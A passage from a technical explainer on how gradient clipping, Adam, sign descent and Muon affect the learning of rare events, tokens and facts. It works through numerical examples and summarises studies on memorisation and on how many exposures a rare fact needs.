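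Neural networks have many minima, so the 2026 paper by Armacki and colleagues uses a weaker definition of success. A run fails if the squared length of the gradient of the expected loss has not fallen to a target ε within t steps. For large t, their bounds on the failure probability are roughly as follows, omitting constants in the exponents.

| Method | Noise | Earlier bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
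| Plain SGD | bounded | exp(−√t) | exp(−t/ln t) |
| Clipped SGD | finite variance | exp(−√t), up to logarithms | exp(−t/ln² t) |
| Clipped SGD | finite moment of order 1.5 only | exp(−t^0.4), up to logarithms | exp(−t^0.8/ln t) |

A finite moment of order 1.5 means that E[‖noise‖^1.5] is finite, but the variance can still be infinite. Armacki and colleagues also constructed a problem on which the failure probability falls no faster than exponentially in t, so the first two bounds are close to the best possible.

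The constants matter a lot when events are rare. For plain SGD, the exponent is ε²/(24M²G²) times t/ln t, where M bounds the noise and G bounds the true gradient. If a rare example makes M equal to 2,000, with G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent reaches one only after about 250 billion steps. A run can also succeed by this definition without learning the rare event, because the event may add almost nothing to the gradient of the expected loss.

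### Clipping and the escape from minima

Clipping also affects which minimum SGD ends up in. Many researchers believe that wide minima perform better on new data than narrow ones, and Şimşekli and colleagues proposed that SGD finds wide minima because its noise is heavy-tailed. Under Gaussian noise, SGD has to climb out of a minimum in many small steps, and the expected escape time grows exponentially with the minimum's depth. If the noise follows a power law, SGD can leave in one jump, so the escape time depends on the minimum's width instead.

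Wang and Rhee worked out what happens when clipping limits every step to a length b. If leaving a minimum takes at least J jumps of that length, the time to leave grows as

η^(−(J(α−1)+1))

as the learning rate η shrinks. Without clipping, one jump is always enough and the time grows as η^(−α) for wide and narrow minima alike. In their one-dimensional simulation, b was 0.5. The two narrow minima were 0.21 from their nearest edges, so one jump sufficed, and the two wide ones were more than 0.6 away and required two. Clipped SGD with heavy-tailed noise spent almost all of its 10 million steps per run near the wide minima. With normal noise it stayed trapped where it began.

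The benefit of clipping depends on heavy-tailed noise. In tests on three image datasets, adding clipping to ordinary small-batch SGD changed accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, apparently because few steps were large enough for clipping to matter. When Wang and Rhee added artificial heavy-tailed noise and then clipped it, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.3% on one dataset and from 74.5% to 76.2% on another. Without clipping, the same noise severely degraded training.

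### How clipping can reverse the gradient

A huge gradient can be a nuisance, but it may also be the only information a training run gets about a rare and harmful event.

Take batches of one and a single parameter whose gradient is −2,000 with probability 0.001 and +1 otherwise. The mean is

0.001 × (−2,000) + 0.999 × 1 = −1.001,

so SGD should increase the parameter. Now clip the gradient at 10. The mean becomes

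0.001 × (−10) + 0.999 × 1 = +0.989,

and training moves the parameter the wrong way. In a typical 1,000 steps, plain SGD makes 999 small moves down and one huge move up, for a net change of +1,001η. With clipping the net change is −989η. The mean has the right sign only if the limit is above 999.

Clipping makes the average step point the wrong way here, so taking more steps makes a wrong result more certain, even though clipping reduces the variance, the usual measure of noise, from 4,000 to 0.12. Plain SGD also moves the wrong way in the 37% of 1,000-step runs that contain no rare event, but it moves in the right direction in the long run.

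Larger batches help if the engineer clips the average gradient of the batch, as is usual for language models.

| Batch size | Batches with the event | Mean gradient after clipping at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | +0.99 |
| 10 | 1.0% | +0.89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.00 |

At a batch size of 1,000, one rare example shifts the average by only about −2, so clipping almost never applies. A large batch doesn't help when engineers clip each example's gradient separately, as they do in differentially private training.

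The 2026 analysis by Armacki and colleagues shows that the length of the bias is at most 4σ²/c, where σ² is the noise variance and c is the clipping limit. In the example this allows a bias of up to 1,600, while the actual bias is 1.99, so the bound is too loose to determine the sign. Their guarantee for clipped SGD relies on raising the limit over time so that the bias disappears. For finite variance they use c = 2G√ln(t + 1). With G ≈ 1, this limit is about 7.4 after a million steps and would pass 999 only after roughly e^250,000 steps. The theorem is correct, but no real run will benefit from it in a case like this one. Engineers generally use a small constant limit anyway, so the bias remains throughout training.

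Clipping is harmless to the direction of training if the noise is symmetric. Write the gradient as μ + z, where μ > 0 is the true gradient and z is equally likely to be positive or negative at every size. Then

E[clip(μ + z)] = ½E[clip(μ + z) + clip(μ − z)]

= ½E[clip(z + μ) − clip(z − μ)] ≥ 0,

because clip(−a) = −clip(a) and clipping never reverses the order of two numbers. The mean may shrink but can't change sign. The 2024 paper by Armacki and colleagues builds on this. For symmetric noise with some probability density around zero, it proves convergence for clipping, sign descent and several related methods, even if the variance is infinite. It also cites a growing number of experiments in which gradient noise looked symmetric.

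That is reassuring about ordinary noise but not about rare events. A harmful event normally pushes the parameters in one direction, with no equally large and rare push the other way. In the example, z is about −1,999 once in a thousand steps and +2 the rest of the time, so a few hundred samples would probably show no variation.

Clipping is also harmless in some asymmetric cases. It does nothing if the limit is above every gradient that occurs. Clipping slows learning but doesn't reverse it if the rare examples push in the same direction as the common ones, or if the rare gradient falls on parameters that the common examples don't update, such as a rare token's own row in the embedding. The danger is greatest when rare and common examples push the same parameters in opposite directions. Adam's normalisation comes after clipping, so it can't restore the size that clipping removed.

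Clipping depends only on the gradient's norm, so it treats a numerical accident and a rare catastrophe the same way. An engineer can tell them apart only by inspecting the batch, as the OLMo 2 team did.

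## How does the optimiser affect the learning of rare tokens?

The optimiser affects how fast a network learns the probability of a rare token and the value that probability settles at. Networks usually learn rare tokens faster with Adam than with SGD, but with some Adam settings the probabilities settle much too low.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare tokens

In the earlier model, which predicts tokens without any context and has one adjustable score per token, gradient descent changes the score of token k by η(pₖ − rₖ) per step, where pₖ is the token's frequency and rₖ is the probability the model gives it.

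Suppose 10,000 tokens follow Zipf's law and all the scores start out equal. Token i should end up twice as likely as token 2i, so the gap between their scores has to grow from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69. In one step it grows by

η[(pᵢ − rᵢ) − (p₂ᵢ − r₂ᵢ)] ≤ η(pᵢ − p₂ᵢ) = ηpᵢ/2,

because rᵢ stays at or above r₂ᵢ along the way. The gap therefore takes at least 1.39/(ηpᵢ) steps to close. That is 14/η steps for ranks 1 and 2, but 68,000/η for ranks 5,000 and 10,000. A higher learning rate helps only up to a point. Above about 21, gradient descent is unstable near the solution, because the scores of the most common tokens overshoot. Even at that rate, the rarer pair needs more than 3,000 steps.

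Sign descent moves every score by the learning rate η at each step, however small the gradient. The final scores span ln 10,000 = 9.2, so none has to move by more than 4.6. With η = 0.01, a move of 4.6 takes about 460 steps for common and rare tokens alike, after which the scores jitter by about 0.01.

Yadav, Xie and Li made this precise in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025, revised 2026). They started with a one-layer transformer, froze everything except the output layer, removed attention, and then gave every token the same embedding, which leaves the model above. Sign descent kept its advantage at each stage. They proved that, for a vocabulary of size V, the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum) after T steps is at most V/(4T) for gradient descent with η = 2, and at most (ln V)² ln T/(4T) for sign descent with a suitable learning rate. The table shows how many steps each bound needs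 to guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.1.

| Vocabulary size | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 1,600 |
| 128,000 | 320,000 | 2,700 |

They also proved a lower bound, using pairs of tokens as above, because an upper bound alone can't show that gradient descent is slow. At any fixed learning rate, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small excess loss grows almost in proportion to V. They have no such result for Adam. Adam beat gradient descent in their tests of the same model, but the existing theory of Adam gives a bound no better than the one for gradient descent.

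Kunstner and Bach had found a similar pattern in a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it and uses squared error. With a vocabulary of V tokens, reducing the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value takes on the order of V^(1−ε) steps with gradient descent and √V with sign descent. For 128,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is about 40,000 steps for gradient descent and 360 for sign descent, ignoring constants. To only halve the excess loss, both need about √V steps. Zipf's law, under which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, is the worst case for gradient descent in this model. If frequencies fell as 1/k² instead, gradient descent would need about 1/ε² steps for any vocabulary size, and sign descent would do worse than gradient descent as vocabularies grew.

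### Experiments with artificial imbalance

Kunstner and colleagues started this line of research in 2024 by training GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

Rare tokens differ from common ones in more than frequency, so the team also created imbalance artificially. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per digit, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. To make each new class, they copied existing images and put a barcode in the corner. Both optimisers reduced the loss on the original digits to zero. On the new classes, which made up half of the data, Adam made progress but gradient descent made almost none. In another test, the two optimisers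 performed similarly on a balanced set of photographs, but a gap appeared when the class sizes followed Zipf's law.

The gap between Adam and SGD also appeared when every step used the full dataset, so it can't be mainly due to rare classes missing from batches or to heavy-tailed gradient noise, a rival explanation. Two other tests support the theory. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped much less than taking the sign of each coordinate, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

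However, imbalance alone does not make gradient descent learn rare classes more slowly. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the inputs of different examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example separately and fits rare classes as quickly as common ones.

### Muon and rare facts

A fact can be rare even if every word in it is common. Rare tokens have their own rows of parameters at the network's input and output, but a rare fact shares weights in the middle layers with many other facts. Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek used for most of V4's parameters, may work better than Adam for learning such facts.

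Muon writes the running average of the gradient of a weight matrix as

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u vectors are at right angles to each other, the v vectors are too, and the numbers s give the strength of each term. (This is the singular value decomposition.) It then sets every non-zero s to 1 and uses the result as the update.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, connect Muon's advantage on rare facts to the way a layer may store them. Suppose that the layer stores fact i as a matrix oᵢkᵢᵀ, where the vector kᵢ stands for the question and oᵢ for the answer, and that the vectors of different facts are at right angles. Early in training, each fact's strength in the gradient is then roughly proportional to its frequency. Muon removes these differences, so it learns rare and common facts at about the same rate.

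Sign descent equalises individual weights, which isn't the same thing. Take two facts with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and let o₁ = k₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and o₂ = k₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The downhill direction is

0.9 o₁k₁ᵀ + 0.1 o₂k₂ᵀ,

a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. All four entries are positive, so sign descent increases all four weights equally. But a matrix of equal entries is a multiple of o₁k₁ᵀ, so this step teaches the network only the common fact. Muon's update is o₁k₁ᵀ + o₂k₂ᵀ, which contains both facts equally. If the two facts used separate weights, sign descent would treat them equally too.

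Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for one layer and a large number of facts. By the time the best-learned fact has a probability near one, Muon has raised every other fact to nearly the same probability, while gradient descent can leave some facts with probabilities near zero. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, can produce either result, depending on how the facts share weights.

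They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the data followed a power law. With Muon, Adam or SGD with momentum, the model quickly became nearly perfect on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, it did best with Muon, followed by Adam and then SGD.

In a separate test on web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content between tokens gave 3.586, or 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the attention weights that determine which tokens to look at gave 9%. Earlier research had found that networks store facts mainly in the feed-forward and content-carrying weights, so the result fits the theory. It doesn't show that learning rare facts caused the improvement on web text, since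 Muon may help those layers for other reasons. Muon also can't learn a fact that is absent from recent batches, because it can only rescale directions that the averaged gradient already contains.

### How much of the gap does imbalance explain?

The imbalance between rare and common tokens doesn't fully explain why SGD can do worse than Adam on text, because the gap also depends on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained 160-million-parameter models on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers. SGD with momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but fell well behind at 1,024. The mix of rare and common tokens was about the same in both cases, but SGD had particular trouble with rare tokens only when the batches were large. With batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD beat Adam on models with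 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

The result can be reconciled with the theory, because gradient descent needs more steps when tokens are more imbalanced, and larger batches leave fewer steps for the same amount of data. With 512 tokens per sequence, the runs with 64 sequences per batch took about 40,000 steps, and those with 1,024 took about 2,500. In the simple model above, the pair of tokens at ranks 5,000 and 10,000 needs more than 3,000 steps at the highest stable learning rate. Momentum allows a higher rate, and Srećković and colleagues found that momentum became crucial with larger batches. They also found that SGD caught up with Adam in long enough runs. Kunstner and colleagues' full-batch experiments are the extreme case, with the largest possible batch and relatively few steps.

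Larger batches also help sign descent in a way that they don't help SGD. For a coordinate with true gradient μ and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ per example, the average sign is

E[sign(g)] = erf(√(B/2) × μ/σ),

where erf is the error function, which is nearly linear around zero. If μ/σ is 0.01, the average sign is 0.06 for B = 64 and 0.25 for B = 1,024. So with a batch 16 times as large, sign descent makes about four times as much progress per step, while the average SGD step stays the same. Yadav and colleagues saw the same dependence on batch size with 10,000 tokens. Sign descent did worse than SGD with batches of 64 and 1,024 tokens and better with 32,768.

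In the broadest test so far, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, molecules and DNA in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. One dataset was the human genome with one token per nucleotide, which gives a vocabulary of only five tokens. Their frequencies are nearly uniform, apart from a marker for unsequenced positions, yet SGD ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's, a difference of 0.127. On a task that predicts a number for each molecule, and so has no classes, SGD's error was about 20% higher than Adam's.

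Imbalance also produced little gap between Adam and SGD in some cases. Zhang and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues that trained a vision transformer on photographs with Zipf-distributed classes. When they modernised the network and added gradient clipping, the gap shrank from 0.183 to 0.012. On a larger image dataset with 19,167 Zipf-distributed classes, SGD beat Adam by about 12%. Changing the architecture alone could reverse the result on that dataset, where SGD was 13% ahead with a standard ResNet but 12% behind after changes to the normalisation, activation function and convolutions.

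In most of their settings, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, though the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied a lot. But Adam led on the genome even with a batch size of 1, and SGD led with a ResNet on images even at 65,536. Their theory allows for all three patterns, but it can't prove that one optimiser will beat the other because it compares upper bounds on the error of simplified versions of the two.

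One of their tests on text supports the imbalance explanation. They trained a 50-million-parameter model using Adam for selected layers and SGD for the rest. Using Adam for only the output layer closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam, and using it for only the input embedding closed 33%. Those are the layers with a separate row for each token. Using Adam for both of them and the normalisation layers closed 88%.

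Imbalance is therefore one cause of the gap, and probably a large one for language models trained with big batches. The experiments with artificial classes show that it can slow SGD down when little else changes. But the genome example shows that a gap can occur without imbalance, and imbalance isn't enough to cause one when batches are small or the architecture suits SGD.

### How rare gradients can mislead Adam

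An optimiser can be fast and still go to the wrong place. The best-known example comes from Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. A single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradient repeats the pattern

C, −1, −1, C, −1, −1, …

with C above 2. The gradients in each cycle add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best value is x = −1. SGD goes there.

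Reddi and colleagues used Adam without momentum (β₁ = 0), a method also known as RMSProp, and set β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. After a few cycles, Adam's running average of the squared gradient repeats too:

| Gradient | Running average v | Change in x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76η |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97η |

The net change per cycle is +0.68η, so x ends up at +1, the worst possible value. The large gradient raises v immediately, which shrinks its own step. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large gradient's contribution to v has mostly decayed, so Adam divides them by much less.

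A β₂ of 0.1 is far below anything used in practice. With β₂ = 0.95 and the same three-step pattern, Adam goes the wrong way only if C is between 2 and about 2.04. The problem is much worse when the large gradient is rarer. If it comes once every 100 steps, it should determine Adam's net direction whenever C is above 99, but with β₂ = 0.95 it does so only when C is above about 460.

Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, Adam goes to the wrong end for some C slightly above 2, even when the gradients come in random order. This error does little harm when C is so close to 2, because if C = 2 + δ, the average loss at the wrong end is only 2δ/3 higher. They also extended the three-step example to several other optimisers, including Muon.

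Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one:

v̂ ← max(v̂, v), then w ← w − ηm/√v̂.

In the example with C = 3, v̂ settles at 8.21, and all three gradients are divided by the same number, 2.86. The net change is (−3 + 1 + 1)η/2.86 = −0.35η, which is in the right direction. But v̂ never falls, so a single abnormally large gradient reduces a parameter's steps for the rest of training.

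The original Adam paper included a proof that Adam converges. Reddi and colleagues showed that this proof was wrong and gave a proof for AMSGrad. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in the AMSGrad proof too and gave a new one. AMSGrad has better guarantees than Adam, but Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

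### Where a rare token's probability settles

The gradients on a rare token's score follow the same pattern as in Reddi and colleagues' example. In most batches a small gradient of size r pushes the score down, and when the token appears a much larger gradient of size 1/B − r pushes it up. Under SGD these pushes balance at the token's true frequency p, and Kar worked out where they balance under RMSProp.

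Suppose that the token appears once every N batches, so p = 1/(NB), and let v₀ be the value of v just after an appearance. The push up is about η/(B√v₀). After n further steps v has fallen to about β₂ⁿv₀, so the push down has grown to ηr/√(β₂ⁿv₀). Setting the push up equal to the sum of the pushes down gives

1/B = r(β₂^(−1/2) + β₂^(−2/2) + … + β₂^(−(N−1)/2)).

Both η and v₀ have cancelled. Now define

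κ = N(1 − β₂) = (1 − β₂)/(pB),

which compares the wait between appearances with the length of Adam's memory, 1/(1 − β₂) steps. For large N, the sum is close to N × (2/κ)(e^(κ/2) − 1), so the probability settles at

r = p × κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

This is below p for every κ above zero. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the pushes up and down equally.

With β₂ = 0.95 and a batch of B = 4,096 tokens, κ is 0.0000122/p. The table shows the effect on tokens of different frequencies, both for this β₂ and for β₂ = 0.999.

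| Token frequency | Wait between appearances | κ at β₂ = 0.95 | r/p at β₂ = 0.95 | r/p at β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 81,920 | 20 steps | 1 | 0.771 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 163,840 | 40 steps | 2 | 0.582 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 409,600 | 100 steps | 5 | 0.224 | 0.975 |
| 1 in 819,200 | 200 steps | 10 | 0.034 | 0.951 |

If 128,000 tokens follow Zipf's law, those with κ above 1 in the β₂ = 0.95 case make up about 24% of the text.

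Real tokens arrive at irregular intervals. With random waits, the same balance gives roughly r = p(1 − κ/2), which reaches zero at κ = 2. The actual value stays above zero because v can't fall below about r², but the bias becomes very large. Long waits cause this bias, because the downward pushes keep growing until the token appears again. This agrees with Kar's simulations of a single token, in which random arrivals made little difference for κ below 1 but lowered the probability by a factor of several hundred on average for κ of 2 or more. Momentum mattered much less. With regular arrivals, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 came within about 6% of RMSProp's result.

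Sign descent does even worse. A token's score falls by η with each batch that lacks the token and rises by at most η with each batch that contains it. So the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling, however low it already is. With 524,288 tokens per batch and a Zipf vocabulary of 128,000, these tokens make up about half of the vocabulary but only 6% of the text. This doesn't contradict the speed results for sign descent, which assume exact gradients or very large batches.

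Momentum makes sign descent less biased, because each appearance of a token then affects the sign of the update for many steps. For a token that appears every 100 steps, with momentum β = 0.95, the predicted probability settles at about 40% of the true frequency instead of continuing to fall. This may partly explain why sign descent did so much better with momentum in Orvieto and Gower's experiments.

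### Does the bias matter in a real language model?

Kar tested the theory on a small neural network that predicts each token from the previous one. The data were synthetic, so the true probabilities were known. Half of the vocabulary's 4,096 tokens never occurred, and each batch had 256 examples. The table shows the mean of ln(r/p) for tokens expected less than once in 20 batches, with r averaged over contexts and p measured in the training data. It also shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution (zero is perfect).

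| Optimiser | Mean ln(r/p) for rare tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −0.22 | 0.094 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.124 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −0.06 | 0.159 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −2.72 | 0.228 |

Adam with β₂ = 0.95 typically gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of their true frequency (a mean of −2.72). The formula for regular arrivals predicted −1.60, so it again underestimated the bias. SGD has no bias of this kind, so its mean of −0.22 must come from unfinished training. Differences of that size between the other optimisers are therefore weak evidence that their biases differ.

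The test is good evidence that a low β₂ causes the bias, since changing β₂ alone almost removed it. It is weaker evidence that the bias explains the worse predictions, because Adam with β₂ = 0.999 had almost no bias on rare tokens but still had a much higher KL divergence than SGD.

Nobody has measured the effect in a large language model, and it is probably small during pretraining. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β₂ = 0.95, but large models also use large batches. With 524,288 tokens per batch, κ is above 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 10 million. With DeepSeek-V4's largest batches, which have 94.4 million tokens, κ is above 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 1.9 billion. The formula also covers only a token's overall score, whereas a real network has to learn in which contexts the token is likely.

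Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 in the small-batch runs where SGD beat Adam, which used 8 and 16 sequences per batch. Those batches held 16,384 tokens, so κ was above 1 for tokens rarer than one in 330,000. These tokens make up about 5% of the text under Zipf's law with a 50,000-token vocabulary, so the bias may have contributed to Adam's worse results but is unlikely to be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning β₁ and β₂ separately brought Adam closer to SGD at batch sizes close to 1.

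Fine-tuning often uses small batches too. When rare tokens matter there, the simplest remedy is to raise β₂, which requires no extra computation per step. Larger batches and AMSGrad also reduce the bias. Another option is Coupled Adam, which uses the same v for every token in the vocabulary and had a mean ln(r/p) of −0.18 in Kar's test. Logit adjustment, which corrects the scores of rare classes, would also raise their probabilities, but it would not remove the cause of the bias.

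## How many examples of a rare case does a network need?

One example can be enough for an image classifier to get a rare case right, while a small language model may need hundreds of exposures to learn a fact reliably. The number depends on the network's size, what else it is learning, and how long it goes between exposures.

### Why a single example can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when much of the data lies in rare subgroups, a classifier has to memorise single examples to get close to the lowest possible error. Suppose a dataset contains many subgroups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and a network can't label a subgroup correctly until it has seen an example of it. Many subgroups will then appear exactly once in a training set of n photographs. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/n,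 so learning the label improves accuracy by about 1/n. Others are outliers that will probably never come up again, so learning their labels is useless. Nobody can tell from a single example how common its subgroup is, so the network has to memorise them all to get the useful ones right.

For example, suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs is drawn from a population with 1,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, and 100,000 outliers, each with a frequency of one in 10 million. About 368 of the subgroups and 100 of the outliers will appear exactly once in the training set. Memorising the labels of these 468 photographs improves accuracy on new photographs by up to 3.7 percentage points, of which the outliers contribute 0.001.

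In general, let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The expected frequency of a subgroup that appears once in the training set is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

and Feldman proved that, on average,

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples the network gets wrong).

If 50,000 subgroups follow Zipf's law and n is also 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This raises its error by 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error is about 15%.

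The theory applies only if learning one example helps with the rest of its subgroup. Under the theory, a network should memorise an observed label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some memorised labels will be wrong. But if many labels are wrong, memorising them can make a network worse, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

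### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real networks depend on single examples in this way. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

P(correct on it after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it).

The researchers trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training data. For each training example, they could then compare the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't, both on that example and on every test image. This avoided removing examples one at a time, which would have required millions of training runs.

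About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is fairly small, but the memorised images include mislabelled ones, which shouldn't help accuracy.

The better evidence comes from Feldman and Zhang, who paired memorised training images with test images they helped the network get right. In each pair, including the training image raised the chance of getting the test image right by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs, involving 2.9% of the test images, most of which were paired with just one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing the paired training images, at most 2% of the training set, cut accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss was on the paired test images, where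 accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Some of these pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which make memorisation look more useful than it would be on new data. But Feldman and Zhang found that most such pairs had an influence above 40 points, and more than 80% of all the pairs were below that level. So the experiment is good evidence that single examples matter, though only for a few per cent of test images.

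### How many exposures does a fact need?

Language models face a harder task than choosing one of a hundred labels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and varied how often each fact appeared. Each biography held about 48 bits of information apart from the name, including 16 for the date of birth. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters can learn roughly four million biographies with 1,000 exposures each, or two million with 100.

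A fact needs more exposures when there is a lot of other text to learn. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless biographies, 100 exposures to the useful text gave a twentieth of the capacity reached without the junk. The reduction in capacity was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful text shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, so much of it came from the model failing to distinguish useful text from junk.

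More recent experiments on ordinary text give similar numbers. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts mixed into their training data. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Larger models need fewer examples of a rare case. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured the lowest frequency at which models reached 80% accuracy on invented biographies, which made up 1% of a web-text dataset. This frequency was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains models to match search queries to web pages, also reports that larger models learned more from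 each exposure, regardless of how many pages they had to learn.

### Forgetting between exposures

The timing of exposures matters as well as their number. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented people and places into the training data of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer jumped after each exposure and then fell.

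The share of the gain that survived fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so forgetting was quick at first and then slowed. Extending this trend to zero gives the interval after which the model has lost the whole gain, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. They concluded that if a fact's appearances are further apart than this, the gains never accumulate and the model never learns it, however long training lasts. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter in tokens, even though each exposure initially taught the model more.

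The threshold is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues warn that the real one may be different. They also found that a model trained on the same passage ten times gained more at first than one trained on ten paraphrases, but forgot faster, and by the end the two were about equal.

They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one, but that further training did not increase how much a model learned per exposure. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that further training did increase it in small transformers trained on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In their 12-layer models, the number of exposures needed to memorise the sequence of rank k was proportional to k^(−0.7), so a sequence 100 times as rare needed only about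 a twenty-fifth as many. Rarer sequences needed fewer exposures because they usually came up later in training, when the model had become better at memorising.

To check this explanation, they replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. The models learned the new set much faster than the old one, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new sequences after training on them once. Since the sequences were random, the improvement can't have come from learning patterns in the data.

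The two results may not conflict. In Nguyen and colleagues' models the improvement eventually stopped, and OLMo may have already passed that point by Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, which had trained on 170 billion tokens.

### From document counts to correct answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in real training data mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

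Rare questions might be harder, so they trained a smaller model twice, once on the full dataset and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. It made little difference to questions with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. The document counts are rough, since a manual check found that only about 60% of the documents counted as relevant had any relevant information.

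They estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That prediction has not held up. To test whether models had stored a fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave them the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. To test whether the models could recall the fact, they asked differently worded questions in both directions. The table shows their results for Gemini 3 Pro, with rarity measured by page views.

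| | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

So this model had stored nearly all the rare facts, and its main difficulty was recalling them. But Wikipedia is widely copied, so even a little-read page may appear many times in the training data. The result gives little evidence about facts that appear in only one or two documents.

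Frequency still matters in models of all sizes. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses a small model with a public training set, and its accuracy more than doubled between the rarest and the most frequent answers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to list academic papers on 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and fitted the formula

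score = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This explained 60% of the variation. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many papers on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. By that measure, a model a little over twice as large can make up for a topic being ten times as rare.

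### Estimating how much is still unseen

A network cannot learn an arbitrary fact that is absent from its training data, however many parameters it has. Surprisingly, we can use the same data to estimate how common such facts are.

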